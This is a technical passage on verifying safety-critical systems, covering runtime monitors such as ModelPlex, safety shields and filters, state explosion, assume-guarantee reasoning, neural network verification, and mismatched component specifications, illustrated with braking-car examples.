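The deterministic model has six adjustable parameters, which describe how the pressure follows the command, how friction changes and how far off the sensors are. When fitted separately to each test case, the model predicted that case well. When a single version was fitted to T3–T8, its mean squared error was 8 to 17 times as large as in the separate fits for pressure, and 2 to 8 times as large for torque. Engineers would need 96 deterministic models to make accurate predictions for every combination of the listed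 temperatures and surfaces.

The researchers then added an uncertainty variable to each of the six parameters and fitted the variables' bounds to runs T3–T8. The resulting reachable sets enclosed all six runs, as the fit requires, and also T1 and T2, which the researchers had held back. One model could therefore replace many, though it predicted a range instead of a single curve.

Two successes out of two are weak evidence of high coverage, since a model that covered only half of all new stops would pass this test one time in four. T1 and T2 were also fairly easy cases, because both were dry stops with the brake initially at 25–50 °C, and each of their conditions also occurs somewhere in T3–T8. The wet stop, T7, was used to fit the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model fitted only to dry stops would have covered it.

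The bound doesn't give a useful guarantee either. Six parameters and six bounds make *p* = 12, and Lützow and colleagues fitted them to six test cases. Even if they had taken the deterministic parameters from other data, so that *p* was 6, the guaranteed coverage would be only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. They also picked the eight conditions deliberately instead of drawing them at random from everyday driving, so it is doubtful that a future stop would be exchangeable with them. They say that eight cases are enough to demonstrate the method, but that useful guarantees would need considerably more, with a wider range of conditions and varied input signals.

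When fitting the bounds, the computer assigned all the uncertainty to the pressure response and the two sensor readings, and none to friction, although the researchers consider friction a primary source of uncertainty. A fixed allowance for error in the torque reading was enough to enclose these runs. But torque is proportional to pressure times friction, so an error in the friction coefficient causes a larger error in torque when the driver brakes harder. A model that covers stops at 54 bar might therefore fail at 80 bar.

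### After a design change

Lützow and colleagues also doubled how strongly the brake-pressure control software responds to errors, and recorded one more stop, T9. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the measurements were partly outside the old model's reachable set. Any safety proof based on the old model would no longer have covered the brake.

The researchers repaired the model by refitting its bounds to T9, while requiring the new uncertainty set to contain the old one scaled by a factor λ. Engineers can set λ to 1 if the system hasn't changed, which keeps everything they learned from the old data, or to 0 to discard that data. The researchers chose 0.99 because a single new stop was too little to rely on. The bound on the pressure response grew from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. The new model was fitted to enclose T9, so it still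 needs to be tested on new data.

When engineers must assess a change before they can measure its effects, they can only widen the uncertainty set by a margin based on judgement or experience and check whether the larger reachable set still avoids the unsafe states. For new brake pads, for example, they might widen the range of decelerations from 7.4–8.2 to 6.5–9 m/s², which raises the required gap at 20 m/s to 41 m. Lützow and colleagues state that this provides no statistical guarantee until measurements of the changed system are available. The proof about the widened model is as rigorous as before, but it applies to the car only if the guessed range covers the decelerations the new pads actually produce.

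### Checking the model while the system runs

Past measurements can't show that today's road resembles the roads in the data. The main way to address this is with a runtime monitor, a program that compares the system's behaviour with the model during operation. It can detect a departure from the model even if nobody foresaw the cause.

The best-developed method for building such monitors is ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) introduces it by remarking that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" doesn't make any car safer. A safety argument must also show that the model fits the car, and ModelPlex checks this using measurements taken while the car is driving.

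The safety proof shows that each round of control and motion in the model preserves the invariant. If the model could also have produced the real system's next round, the invariant will still hold afterwards. The monitor therefore has to check in every round whether the model has a run from the previous measurements to the current ones.

Searching for such a run while the car is moving would take too long. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ModelPlex instead uses a theorem prover in advance to turn "the model has a run from these values to those" into a formula that contains only arithmetic and comparisons. The prover also proves that this formula guarantees the original condition. The car's computer then only has to insert the measured numbers. A companion tool, VeriPhy, translates the formula into machine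 code and proves that rounding errors don't invalidate the result.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a very small example. A car has to stay at a positive position *x*, and its controller sets the velocity *v* directly, at least once every *T* seconds. The model allows any velocity for which *x* + *Tv* > 0. If a plus sign marks the values just after a decision, the monitor for the controller is

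*x*⁺ = *x* and *x* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 and *t*⁺ = 0.

The monitor requires the decision to leave the position unchanged, set a velocity that keeps the car at a positive position until the next decision, and restart the clock *t*. At *x* = 10 m and *T* = 0.5 s, it accepts reversing at 19 m/s and rejects reversing at 21 m/s. The check does not depend on how the controller chose the velocity, so the controller can be an unverified neural network.

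A different monitor checks the physical motion. Platzer's ball model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the theorem is that it never rises above its starting height. The monitor raises an alarm unless the ball leaves the ground as fast as it arrived. An alarm doesn't always mean danger, because every real ball leaves the ground more slowly than it arrived and still never rises above its starting height.

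A monitor derived from the proof checks the stopping distance, which gives a warning while the car can still brake. If a monitor checks only the safety property itself, for example that the car is at least 30 cm from any other car, a collision may be unavoidable by the time it detects a violation. Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the property itself works for some software, which can stop when it detects a violation, but that a car can't undo one.

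### What a monitor can miss

A monitor compares the model with sensor readings, which are never exact. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to sensors with a known maximum error Δ. The monitor accepts a pair of readings if some pair of values within Δ of them fits the model. But if it compares only successive readings, a slow drift can go undetected, because the permitted error grows to 2Δ(*n* + 1) after *n* steps. In their example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another with a Δ of 0.1. The readings start to drift at the sixth time step, and the monitor raises no alarm until the eighth. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying bounds forward from all earlier readings. Their theorems apply only if the true error never exceeds Δ, so they don't cover a broken sensor.

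A monitor also depends on the software that turns sensor data into the variables of the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, makes this point and adds that some verified properties can't be monitored at runtime. If a car's vision system fails to recognise an obstacle, the monitor receives data describing an empty road and reports that the car is driving safely, as it would be if the road were empty.

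Experiments show how often realistic systems stay within their models. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, built a monitor for a vehicle that follows a planned path to within 1 m and tested it in a driving simulator. The steering and speed decisions rarely failed the monitor's check, but the motion failed more often because the simulator's physics was more complicated than the model's. With conventional feedback controllers, the failure rate ranged from 3.95% on a slow course with tight turns to 66% on a fast course with wide curves. The researchers saw no safety violations on any course, but the proof didn't apply for most of the drive on the fast one, so it can't explain why the vehicle was safe there.

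*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) adapts the same model to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in both a simple and a more detailed simulator, and split the recordings into stretches that each end at a target point. According to the model's theorems, the car stays close to its planned path and can reach the target at about the right speed. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the stretches fell into the following groups.

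| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor satisfied, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Monitor satisfied, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Monitor violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Monitor violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

When the monitor was satisfied, the car reliably reached its target, and most violations coincided with a real miss. This is good evidence that the monitor measures something useful. But between a sixth and a quarter of the stretches were outside the verified model, and in the detailed simulator with a tolerance of 0.05 m, more than half were. The figures also exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one that failed without producing a recording. Ishii analysed the recordings afterwards, so the monitor never had to intervene.

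Engineers can also prove in advance that a neural network's decisions will satisfy the controller's monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. Prebet and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned to drive on a simulated highway, and found many unsafe decisions. They traced part of the problem to differences between the simulator and the written specification of the case study, which meant that the networks had trained under different rules from those in the proof. Even a successful proof of this type covers only the network's decisions, not the car's motion.

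### The need for a fallback

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take control, which in a car usually means emergency braking. How well this works depends on what caused the alarm.

The monitor can catch a bad decision by the controller before it takes effect. Mitsch and Platzer prove that replacing the decision with a suitable fallback action preserves the invariant, provided the car then moves as the model predicts. But the monitor can detect that the car's motion has departed from the model only after it has happened. For this case, they prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted at the start of the violation and the motion had then followed the model. On a real road, the cause of the violation may still be present. Bohrer and colleagues accordingly note that when the motion fails the check, their vehicle brakes without the strong guarantee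 it otherwise has.

A monitor can correctly detect that a car is not behaving as modelled, but too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the car on the wet road is doing 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 35 m ahead, and it covers 10 m before the brakes take hold. After another 0.1 s its speed should have dropped to 19.2 m/s, but it is 19.6 m/s. The monitor detects the difference and triggers emergency braking, which the car is already doing. The obstacle is now 23 m away and the car needs 48 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at the same speed as it would have without the monitor.

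A fallback that works outside the model needs a safety argument with weaker assumptions, and the system has to stay in states where that argument holds. For example, a car could always keep the 60 m gap it needs at 20 m/s in the rain. But engineers would like it to keep the larger gap only when it has reason to, so it has to learn how well its brakes work before it needs them.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed a way to do this with a proof. A shield is a monitor that also replaces unsafe actions. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a certain point, but its actual acceleration differs from the commanded one *u*. It is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both numbers and tightens them as the train measures its own acceleration. Its braking distance at speed *v* is

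*v*²/(2(θ_low*B* − φ_high)),

where *B* is the strongest braking command, θ_low the lower bound on θ and φ_high the upper bound on φ. Take a train at 30 m/s with *B* = 1 m/s². With bounds of 0.8 and 0.1, the shield allows 643 m for stopping. Once measurements have improved them to 0.95 and 0.02, it allows 484 m. The researchers prove safety in advance for all values of the bounds, so the train's computer doesn't need a new proof each time they change.

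The guarantee is probabilistic, because the measurements are noisy, and it depends on the form of the model. If the wheels grip during gentle braking but slide during hard braking, the formula θ*u* + φ is wrong, and measurements from gentle braking will make the shield's bounds too tight. The bounds in this example can only tighten, which is reasonable if θ and φ are constant but not if the rails ice over during the journey. Feng and colleagues handle some changes in another version, where the slope of the track varies with position and the shield loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. This version still assumes a known limit on how quickly the slope can change.

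### Safety filters on learned models

For many robots, such as an arm that works from camera images in a cluttered kitchen, nobody can write down good equations of motion. Researchers have therefore used models that a neural network has learned from data to build safety filters, which override dangerous actions as a shield does.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) describes a filter in which a vision network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network learns to predict how this state will change when the robot acts, and a classifier learns which latent states count as failures. The filter uses these predictions to keep the robot away from failures. The model's variables, law of motion and unsafe set all come from training data, and an error in any of them can let a dangerous action through.

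One way to make a learned model safer is to keep the system where the model is reliable. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the model's estimated uncertainty is high. As the system collects more data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter becomes less restrictive. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, their method had about a hundredth as many failures as established methods for safe learning. This filter accounts for the model's limits better than an ordinary one does, but the uncertainty estimate is itself learned and can be low where the model is wrong.

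*CrossSafe* (2026) tests a filter on a system that was not in its training data. The researchers trained a single filter on four types of robot body at a time and tested it on those four and on a fifth. Without the filter, the robots collided in 64.1% of runs. With it, they collided in 39.8% of runs on the bodies it had trained on and 49.8% on the unfamiliar one, where it changed only 9.2% of the robot's actions. These are real improvements, but they are far from a guarantee of safety. The benefit also varied between bodies. On the Franka Panda arm, which the researchers regard as the clearest test of transfer to a new body, collisions fell only from 66.0% to 60.4%. On one of the five bodies, the filter didn't reduce the average collision rate at all when it had not trained on that body.

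## The computational cost of verifying a system part by part

Measurements and monitors can show how well a model fits the real system, but someone must still prove that the model is safe. The computation needed for that proof can grow exponentially with the number of components, which limits how large and detailed a model can be.

### State explosion

If a system has ten components and each can be in any of 100 states, the whole system has up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Computer scientists call this exponential growth "state explosion". Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only one more 100-state component in the same time.

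Real systems don't reach every combination of states, but the number they do reach still grows steeply. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) ran TLC, a widely used model checker, on two-phase commit. In this protocol, a manager asks several participants whether they can complete a transaction, then tells them all to commit or all to abort. With nine participants, TLC checked about 10 million states in nearly ten minutes to prove that no two participants ever disagree. With ten, it had checked over 48 million states after an hour without finishing.

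Symbolic methods save work by describing many states with one formula. For a system of ten components, the formula "each component is in one of its first 50 states" covers about 10¹⁷ joint states with ten short conditions, and a model checker can calculate with it directly. This works well when the components are nearly independent or related in simple ways. Otherwise the formula can become as unwieldy as the list of states it replaces. For example, binary decision diagrams, a classic data structure for such formulas, grow exponentially with the number of digits when they represent the multiplication of two whole numbers.

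Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem irrelevant. If three states per component are enough for a system of ten components, 10²⁰ joint states become 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The merged model allows every behavior of the detailed one and possibly others, so a counterexample may be a false alarm, in which case the tool has to restore some of the details. If safety depends on most of those details, most of the reduction is lost.

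Partial-order reduction avoids checking different orders of the same steps when the order doesn't affect the result. Ten components that each take one independent step can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 joint states. All these orders end in the same state, so if the property doesn't depend on the states in between, the checker can follow one order and visit only 11 states. The method stops helping when the components read and write shared data, because the order then affects the result.

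Every known method for deciding whether communicating finite-state components can reach an unsafe state takes exponential time in some cases. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve given unlimited time but only memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

### The assume-guarantee rule

An obvious way to avoid the joint states is to check each component separately. But a component is rarely safe in every environment, so its proof needs an assumption about the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning writes this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. For two components, the basic rule is

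⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and ∥ for two components running together. If M₁ and M₂ have a million states each, the whole system may have 10¹². If A has ten states, each of the two checks on the left involves at most about ten million, apart from a small factor for P. M₂ has to satisfy A unaided, because an argument in which each component relies on the other can be unsound without further conditions.

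*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input accepts a message, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the message, delivers it and acknowledges it. Property P requires accepting and delivering to alternate, starting with accepting.

Input can't guarantee P on its own. If its partner acknowledged a message without delivering it, Input would accept a second message while the first was still undelivered. A suitable assumption A is that the partner handles one message at a time and delivers each one before acknowledging it. Input satisfies P under A, and Output satisfies A, so the channel satisfies P.

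The hard part of using the rule is choosing A, which has to be weak enough that Output satisfies it and strong enough to verify Input. "The partner may do anything" is true of Output but doesn't help verify Input. "The partner never acknowledges or delivers anything before it has delivered two messages" fails because Output doesn't behave that way. If the system is safe, a complete description of M₂ always works as A, but checking M₁ under it amounts to checking the whole system. A useful assumption leaves out most of what M₂ does and keeps what is needed to verify M₁, but some designs have no such assumption.

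### Learning the assumption automatically

Păsăreanu and colleagues search for A with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton through queries. The target is the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those behaviours of the environment under which M₁ satisfies P. For each sequence of actions that L* queries, a model checker runs M₁ on the sequence to determine whether it belongs to the target. Once L* has enough results, it constructs a candidate automaton for A.

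The model checker then tests the two conditions of the rule. If M₁ can violate P under the proposed A, the counterexample gives L* a behaviour that A must exclude. If M₂ can violate A, the tool tries the violating behaviour on M₁. If P then fails, the tool has found a real error in the system. Otherwise, A was too strict and L* has to allow the behaviour.

For the channel, L* first generates the assumption that the partner may receive and acknowledge messages at any time but never delivers any. The model checker finds that Input could then accept two messages in a row. The second candidate is the assumption given above, and it passes both tests. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a version of Output that can receive several messages before delivering one. This version violates the second candidate, but the system still satisfies the property because Input never sends a second message before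 the first is acknowledged. L* loosens the assumption and succeeds with its fourth candidate.

If the weakest assumption has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. The number of questions about individual sequences grows in proportion to *kn*² + *n* log *m*, where *k* is the number of actions in the interface and *m* is the length of the longest counterexample. This is manageable if *n* is small, but L* describes the assumption by a deterministic automaton, which can have exponentially more states than M₁. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* (Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou) proposes building the assumption from a simplified version of the other component instead, in which case the assumption need not be deterministic.

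### How often splitting saves work

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether learned assumptions make it possible to verify larger systems. For each system and property in a set, they tried every way of dividing the system into two parts, using the verification tools FLAVERS and LTSA. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. In results they called discouraging, splitting handled a larger system than checking the whole in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger.

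This is strong evidence because the experiment tried every way of splitting the system in two, so a poor choice of split can't explain the result. An ordinary user would probably get worse results, because finding the best split can take more work than the verification itself. The experiment doesn't cover splits into three or more parts, or assumptions written by people who understand the system.

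Păsăreanu and colleagues summarise an earlier study with more favourable results. It checked four properties of a simulated self-service petrol station and nine of Chiron, a graphical user interface system. For most of these properties, learning performed better than checking the whole system at once, and the learned assumption often had a single state. The two findings are compatible, because a method can perform better at one system size without making much larger systems feasible to check.

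Păsăreanu and colleagues then ran their own experiments on some of the harder properties from that study and on software for NASA's Mars rovers. They divided the systems into more than two parts and used an improved version of learning that starts with only some of the interface's actions and adds others as needed. The table shows the times for the largest versions, with a limit of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory.

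| System and property | Whole system | Part by part |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 0.8 s | 46.9 s |
| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | 1.2 s | 6.6 s |
| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | 1.5 s | not finished |
| Mars rover, 5 users | 27.7 s | 35.2 s |
| Mars rover, 6 users | out of memory | 91.8 s |

Across the 16 cases, checking the whole system at once was faster than checking it part by part whenever the whole-system check finished. The whole-system check ran out of memory on the rover with six users, the one case that only the part-by-part check solved. The part-by-part check often needed less memory on the larger versions, but it failed in three cases that the whole-system check solved within two seconds.

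Some systems are much better suited to being verified in parts. In *Automating Compositional Verification*, Giannakopoulou describes a model of spacecraft docking with control software, a state estimator and four types of sensor. Checking the whole model ran out of memory after more than 13 million states, while checking it part by part took seconds and never needed more than 60,000 states at once. This is a selected example of success, and Giannakopoulou says the technique is "not a panacea" and performs well when the interfaces and assumptions are small.

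Dardik and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024 with a different way of splitting the system. Their tool builds the state graph of one component, merges states that look the same from outside, adds the next component, and stops once it has shown that the system is safe. The tool finished two-phase commit with ten participants in about a minute, whereas TLC had failed after an hour. Over 33 test cases with four processor threads each, the tool solved 32 and TLC solved 24. The tool was faster in 11 cases, TLC was faster in 14, and they tied in 8. One of the tool's four threads ran TLC on the whole system, so some of its 32 successes came from the ordinary method. A version that used only splits chosen by hand solved 29.

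The gain was smaller when Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, used splitting to find invariants. An existing tool took 34.8 s to find one for the whole two-phase commit protocol. Splitting the protocol into three parts and working on them in parallel took 30.4 s, the time for the slowest part. The three parts together used 52 s of computing time, so splitting shortened the wait but did not reduce the total computation.

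Dardik and Kang's second example was an industrial protocol that keeps copies of a MongoDB database consistent. The tool failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol. After they divided it into three parts, the tool succeeded on one, and they completed the other two with manual work. In both examples they divided the system and wrote the assumptions by hand, and they describe automating the search for assumptions as a significant research problem in its own right.

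Later work has found more cases where splitting helps, especially when a system divides naturally into several parts. In the 2024 experiments, the hand-chosen splits were faster than single-threaded TLC in every case with at least four parts. But splitting doesn't reliably save work, and the published times leave out the hours people spend finding good assumptions.

### Errors in chains and loops

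Splitting a system with continuous quantities, such as speeds and distances, also makes the analysis less precise. The analysis of each component over-approximates the range of its possible outputs, and the next analysis takes that range as its input and widens it further. If each of ten analyses in a chain widens the range by 10%, the final range is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as wide as it should be.

Much of this error comes from losing the connections between quantities. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at the same speed, which may be anything from 19 to 21 m/s, so the gap between them stays constant. If the analysis of each car passes on only that car's range of speeds, the combined analysis has to allow for a rear car at 21 m/s behind a front car at 19 m/s. After ten seconds, the computed set includes gaps 20 m shorter than the real one.

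A feedback loop can make this error grow exponentially. Suppose a car is up to 1 m from its intended position, and at each step a controller corrects a tenth of the deviation. A deviation *d* gets a correction of −*d*/10, which leaves 0.9*d*, so after 50 steps the car is within about 5 mm of its intended position. An analysis that uses only the ranges of the deviation and the correction adds a deviation between −1 and 1 m to a correction between −0.1 and 0.1 m. The result is between −1.1 and 1.1 m, because it includes cases where the controller steers the wrong way. After 50 steps the computed range extends to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 m on either side.

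Like any over-approximation, this one can only cause false alarms. Replacing the range in the controller's guarantee with the relation "the correction is −*d*/10" fixes the problem. Tools can represent linear relations like this one with zonotopes, a type of set that records how quantities vary together. Curved relations still cause errors, which a tool can reduce by dividing the set into smaller pieces and analysing each one. But halving the range of each of ten quantities produces 1,024 pieces, so the number of cases again grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

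### Neural networks as components

A neural network is difficult to verify even on its own. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and output zero otherwise (off). If the on-off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system often used as a test case, have 300 such neurons each, so each network can have up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

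For ReLU networks, deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input is a counterexample, but no known algorithm can always quickly find one or show that none exists.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 sets of problems. A typical problem is to prove that a network gives an image the same label after any change to its pixels up to a certain size. The time limits for the problems in each set add up to at most six hours, and the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

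The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs. If the result is inconclusive, it picks a neuron, considers the cases "on" and "off" separately, and repeats the process. Each split can double the number of cases. A new technique in the 2025 version cut the running time by more than half on one type of problem. In the worst case, where every split doubles the work, halving the running time allows only one more level of splitting in the same amount of time.

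The problem sets include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but a network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether the tools can verify it. When the allowed change to an image is tiny, most neurons stay either on or off across all the allowed images, so only a few need splitting. The ACAS Xu networks are about 10,000 times smaller, but their properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, which leaves many more neurons undecided. For larger networks and inputs, NNV, another tool in the competition, now includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Some language models have about a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many as VGG-16.

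These problems concern a network's output for a single set of inputs. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for networks in closed loops, where the network's decisions affect the physical system and therefore the network's later inputs. If a network with 300 neurons controls a car and makes ten decisions a second, a proof that covers only the first five seconds has to account for 50 decisions and up to 15,000 on-off choices. The computed set after each decision is the starting set for the next, so errors can build up as they did for the car with the simple controller.

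With an invariant, a proof doesn't have to follow the loop step by step. When Prebet and colleagues tried to prove that a network always satisfies its controller's monitor, they were in effect using the assume-guarantee rule. The monitor's condition is the assumption A, which the proof about the car's motion relies on and the network has to satisfy. This approach involves checking one decision instead of 50 and sets no limit on how long the system runs. But the network has to decide correctly in every state that satisfies the invariant, which is a much larger set of inputs than small changes to one image.

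### What AI provers change

AI systems can now write very large machine-checked proofs, which greatly reduces the human labour of verification. They can also propose invariants and assumptions like those that Dardik and Kang wrote by hand. A badly chosen assumption A wastes time but can't lead to a false conclusion, because a model checker or proof checker still tests both conditions of the rule. AI may make splitting worthwhile where finding an assumption used to take more effort than splitting saved.

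No prover, human or machine, can find a short proof of safety if none exists. If the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are different, as most computer scientists believe, then for some families of safe systems made of communicating components, even the shortest proofs of safety grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the system. The same is true of some families of safe neural networks if NP differs from coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof.

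Engineers seldom build systems like that deliberately. They usually have a reason to believe a design is safe, and a prover can often turn that reason into a proof of manageable length. Training a neural network doesn't produce such a reason, so even a very capable prover may have little to work with besides the network's parameters.

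## When the guarantees of components fail to combine

Even with unlimited computing power, correct proofs about the components of a system may not combine into a proof about the whole. The assume-guarantee rule works only if one component's guarantee implies the other's assumption. When separate teams write the guarantee and the assumption, the implication can fail in ways that neither team can detect from its own proof.

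### A perception unit and a braking controller

Suppose one team builds a perception unit, which finds obstacles in camera images, and another builds a braking controller for a car that travels at 20 m/s. Each team proves its component correct:

Perception: in clear conditions, the unit detects every obstacle by the time it is 50 m away.

Braking: if the unit detects an obstacle at least 60 m away, the car stops before reaching it.

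The braking team chose 60 m because the car needs that much to stop on a wet road, including the 10 m it covers before the brakes take hold.

Both proofs are correct, but together they don't show that the car is safe. If the unit first detects an obstacle at 50 m, it meets its guarantee, but the controller's assumption is false. On a wet road the car has 40 m left when the brakes take hold, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). On a dry road it would stop with 15 m to spare, so tests in dry weather wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

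The teams can fix the numbers with a better camera or a lower speed. At 18 m/s the car needs 49.5 m to stop on the wet road, so detection at 50 m is enough. The phrase "in clear conditions" is harder to fix. The controller's assumption doesn't mention conditions, so the teams have to include the phrase in the guarantee for the whole car and agree on what it means. The perception team may mean that there is no rain or fog in the air, which can be true while the road is still wet from a shower. If the braking team takes the phrase to mean a dry road and goes back to assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car is unsafe again.

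Writing "60 m" into the controller's specification doesn't extend the camera's range. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport stress this point in *Composing Specifications* (1993), where they distinguish an assumption about the environment from a constraint on it. For example, a computer can't stop its user from pressing two keys at once. If its specification assumes this never happens, the computer is guaranteed to work properly only for users who press one key at a time.

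### One word with two meanings

Now suppose the perception team improves its unit so that it detects obstacles at 60 m. The guarantee and the assumption now use the same distance and the same word, "detects", so a proof checker would accept the combination. But the perception team counts an obstacle as detected once the unit has marked it in a single image. Shadows and reflections cause too many single marks, so the controller brakes only when the unit has marked the obstacle in five consecutive images. At ten images a second, the fifth comes 0.4 s after the first. By then the obstacle is 52 m away, and on a wet road the car hits it at 8 m/s.

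The outcome could be worse, because a unit that marks the obstacle once at 60 m and then loses it also satisfies the perception team's guarantee. If the unit misses every fifth image, the controller never brakes. The two teams may also measure distance differently, for example one from the camera and the other from the front bumper, which could easily take up another two metres.

The proof checker accepts the combination because, in logic, two occurrences of the same name denote the same quantity. If the teams had used two names, somebody would have had to define how they are related. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, calls such a definition an interface refinement. In his example, a specification describes sending messages, and engineers implement it with a system that sends packets. One message may take several packets, so it makes no sense to ask whether the system satisfies the specification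 until somebody has defined which packets represent which message.

For the car, the definition would make the controller's "detected" true when the unit's "detected" has been true for five images in a row. With this definition included, the proof fails, as it should, because the unit's guarantee covers only one image. The definition also needs its own evidence, because it is a claim about how the two components are connected.

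A model can also leave out real behaviour by treating several events as one. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a keyboard. If the model represents typing a character as a single action, it can't describe a user who presses a second key before releasing the first.

### Components that rely on each other

The perception unit may depend on the controller as well. Suppose its images blur at high speed, and the teams prove the following:

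Perception: the measured gap stays accurate as long as the speed stays at or below 20 m/s.

Braking: the speed stays at or below 20 m/s as long as the measured gap stays accurate.

Each proof assumes what the other concludes. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" don't prove P or Q, because both statements are true when P and Q are false. Here, however, the conclusion that both properties hold may still be correct. If the car starts slowly and with an accurate measurement, one property would have to fail first, and each proof rules out its own component failing while the other still works.

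Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two processes to illustrate when this reasoning is valid. The variables *c* and *d* both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other is 0. Together they keep both at 0 forever, because neither variable can change first.

The circular argument fails when "is eventually 1" replaces "is always 0". Each process still meets its specification, since it will copy a 1 if the other variable becomes 1. The argument would conclude that both variables eventually become 1, but both stay at 0.

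"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment, and one can ask which process failed first. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which a run can violate without there being a moment at which it fails, so the argument about the first failure does not apply.

A car could crash if its safety proof relies on two guarantees that depend on each other. Suppose the perception unit guarantees that it will eventually confirm an obstacle if the car eventually slows down enough for a sharp image, and the controller guarantees that it will eventually slow the car down if the unit eventually confirms an obstacle. Both guarantees hold even if each component waits for the other and the car hits the obstacle at full speed. Deadlines would expose the problem, because a component that misses a deadline fails at a definite moment. If the unit can confirm the obstacle only after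 the car has slowed down, and the car slows down only after the unit has confirmed the obstacle, the components can't both meet their specifications, whatever the deadlines are.

The argument also requires that a component's guarantee can fail only after its assumption has failed. If the two processes copied each other's values instantly, *c* and *d* could both jump to 1 at the same moment, with neither process failing first. This can't happen if the components take some time to react.

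The main theorem in *Composing Specifications* requires the assumptions to be safety properties but allows the guarantees to include liveness properties. This is useful because a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. For example, a machine that never replied would satisfy the xv6 theorem.

Circular reasoning is often the natural way to explain why a design works. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two processes compute the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*. One subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. Starting from 12 and 18, they reach 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. In a more realistic version, each process first copies the other's number and then subtracts the copy, which might be out of date. The copy is good enough if the other number doesn't change in the meantime. It doesn't, because each process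 changes its number only when that number is the larger one, so the correctness of each process depends on the other following this rule.

Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that any compositional circular assume-guarantee rule either allows some false conclusions or fails to prove some true ones. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several existing rules are incomplete and gave one that is both sound and complete, but it needs additional assertions about the interface, which someone may have to find on top of the assumptions and guarantees.

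### Secrecy

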